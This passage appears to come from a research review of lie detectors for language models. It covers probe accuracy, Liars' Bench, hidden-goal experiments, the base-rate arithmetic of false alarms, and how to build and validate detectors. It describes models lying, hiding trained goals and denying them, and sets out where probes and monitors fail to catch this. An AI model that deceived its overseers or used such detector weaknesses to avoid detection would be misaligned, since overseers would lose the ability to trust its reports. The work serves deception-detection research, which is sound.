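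The probes can't establish whether they detect truth or the model's answer, because the researchers trained a separate one for each instruction. If a model always reverses its answer under the deceptive instruction, the statements it labels false are exactly the true ones. A probe for the answer is then also a probe for truth with the sign reversed, so its accuracy can't distinguish the two. A better test would train a probe under the truthful instruction and apply it under the deceptive one. The probe would be detecting truth if it still scored true statements higher, and the answer if its scores reversed.

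Long and colleagues also compared sparse features. In Llama, the average features under the deceptive instruction moved sharply away from those under the truthful one around layers 10 to 15, while the truthful and neutral averages stayed close. This shift might serve as a warning sign, but it could simply reflect the instruction, which calls the model dishonest. A detector based on it might miss lies that nobody asked for. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) gives reason for caution, reporting that features with deception-related labels failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying, although features in an insider-trading test showed clearer patterns.

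### Liars' Bench and larger models

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest replies that four models wrote, in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the benchmark's threshold, probes trained on instruction pairs are near chance on most of the datasets. In the hardest one, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. On this dataset, a probe of this kind on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. At layer 40, the lies mostly scored above the dataset's honest answers, but none of the 139 lies reached the threshold, which was set outside the dataset to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

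The 0.936 is also less impressive than it looks, because checking whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Directions derived from having the model play deceptive and honest characters scored about 0.72 on these replies, which is within the range for random directions (up to 0.733).

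They then built a direction to track whether the model knows an answer. They took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, added the same scripted denial after each, and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies from Llama and 0.840 on those from Mistral. It barely beat random directions on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies.

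Even this may not be lie detection, because the lies and the honest denials are responses to different questions. EleutherAI demonstrated the problem with 120 trivia questions to which Gemma 3 27B gave the same response, "I don't know." Three other models, given only the text, separated lies from honest denials with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by predicting that Gemma could answer the questions they could answer themselves.

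Label errors add further uncertainty to Liars' Bench scores. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check a related dataset, in which models under pressure choose wrong answers. The checking model disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the replies labeled as lies.

Cooney and colleagues also ran the broadest test across models. On lies that prompts had induced, all four of their detectors tended to work better on more capable models, in a sample of 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5:

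| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instruction pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had selected those lies because they were visible in that reasoning. Training wasn't the only cause of the declines. The instruction-pair probe also scored 0.5 when the model was prompted, not trained, to hide the user's gender, so it had trouble with this sort of lie in general. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted lies, which suggests that fine-tuning did weaken it.

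Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with more varied data and larger probes. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half the transcripts contain a falsehood, usually a statement that contradicts something earlier in the same transcript. They trained on up to 152,980 of the transcripts. Their most flexible probe was a small transformer that reads many tokens at six layers. In one test, two fine-tuned models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of lies while flagging 3% of honest denials. This is a stronger test than comparing answers to different questions, because the text gives no clue to which denial is a lie.

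Across eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study, the median AUROC was 0.908, with five between 0.904 and 0.997 and the lowest at 0.63. A simpler method, asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies, did as well, with a median of 0.913. Much of the success may therefore come from asking the model directly, and the results don't show that a single truth direction is enough.

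### What an alarm is worth

A detector's error rates don't reveal how often its alarms are right, because that also depends on how common lies are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest statements, and one statement in 1,000 is a lie. Per million statements, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest statements | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
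| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,940 alarms, 950 are right, or 8.7%. Catching every lie would raise this only to 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. When lies are rare, reducing false alarms matters far more than catching the last few lies. If one statement in ten were a lie, as might happen when investigators question a model they already suspect, 91% of the original detector's alarms would be right.

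Current detectors fall well short of this example. Al Zami and colleagues set cutoffs that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, and the best of six detectors caught 47% of lies. If one statement in 1,000 were a lie, only 4.5% of that detector's alarms would be correct. About one in 1,900 of the statements it passed would still be a lie, roughly half the initial rate.

### Building and judging a detector

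A detector's training data should include both affirmations and denials. A probe trained only on affirmations can score true denials as false and false ones as true, and many important lies are denials, such as "I did not delete the file." The data should also cover many kinds of falsehood. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truths performed near chance on sycophantic lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues' success suggests that variety helps.

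An alternative is to run a separate probe for each kind of lie, as Natarajan and colleagues recommend, but the false alarms add up. If ten probes each flag 1% of honest statements independently, together they flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. To keep the total near 1%, each probe's threshold would have to be set so that it flags only about 0.1% of honest statements.

Developers should choose the layer by how well a probe transfers to kinds of falsehood left out of its training, since many layers can be nearly perfect on familiar examples. The jump from 0.109 to 0.936 between two layers of Llama shows how much the choice can matter. Ying and colleagues chose their layer by performance across five kinds of truth. The final test should use different kinds from those used to choose the layer, because the choice favors the kinds it was based on.

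A lie detector's final test should use kinds of lie that played no part in its training or tuning. Anthropic reports that models fine-tuned to detect lies had an AUROC of 0.95 on the types they had trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others in one experiment. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests its probes on three settings from Liars' Bench left out of training. The test should also include lies and honest statements with identical wording, as well as innocent fiction and role-play, and its threshold should be fixed in advance.

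Finally, users shouldn't treat the absence of a flag as evidence of honesty unless they know how many relevant lies the detector misses. A detector may flag nothing because the model is sincerely wrong or because it misleads by omission. The internal state that the detector measures may also change with context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so. Their probe flagged 94% of these denials. When the prompt said that the user had a free account, the model behaved normally and still denied having the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in that role. If so, the probe was right about the model's current state, but its result would have misled anyone trying to find out how the model treats other customers.

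### The case for using imperfect detectors

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope for lie detectors from a weak one. The strong hope is that a detector could justify claiming with 95% confidence that, for example, "this model does not believe it has a certain goal". They consider this well out of reach. The weak hope is that detectors can contribute to a wider investigation, even if they detect only something that tends to accompany lying.

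A linear probe takes little compute because it reuses activations the model has already computed and needs only one weighted sum per reply. It can therefore screen every reply, leaving checks that need more compute for the few it flags. In the example above, suppose a second check also catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest statements. Applied to the 10,940 alarms, it would leave about 1,000, of which 90% would be right. This assumes the two checks make independent errors. If both tend to flag fiction, the improvement will be smaller.

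Probes may also detect information that the text doesn't contain. The research organization FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that monitors reading only text can't access knowledge a model has but doesn't express, and that these monitors must be capable enough to supervise the model. The hidden-goal experiment supports the first claim.

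Probes did less well in the Aletheia's Quest contest. The organizers' three probes averaged AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.64, while a model that judged the text alone averaged 0.76. EleutherAI's text-only method reached 0.926. Adding information from inside the model raised this to 0.945, and most of the gain came from having the model judge its own conversation. Each of the five linear probes that EleutherAI later tested gave inverted scores on at least one dataset. But most of the contest's lies seem to have concerned facts that another model could check, and EleutherAI doubts that a weaker judge will do as well once models make claims the judge can't check.

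A model's answers often don't seem to depend on the truth direction that a detector reads. The detector can still be useful if that direction correlates with lying. But the correlation may not hold in a new setting, so users need to keep checking the detector against lies they have confirmed by other means.
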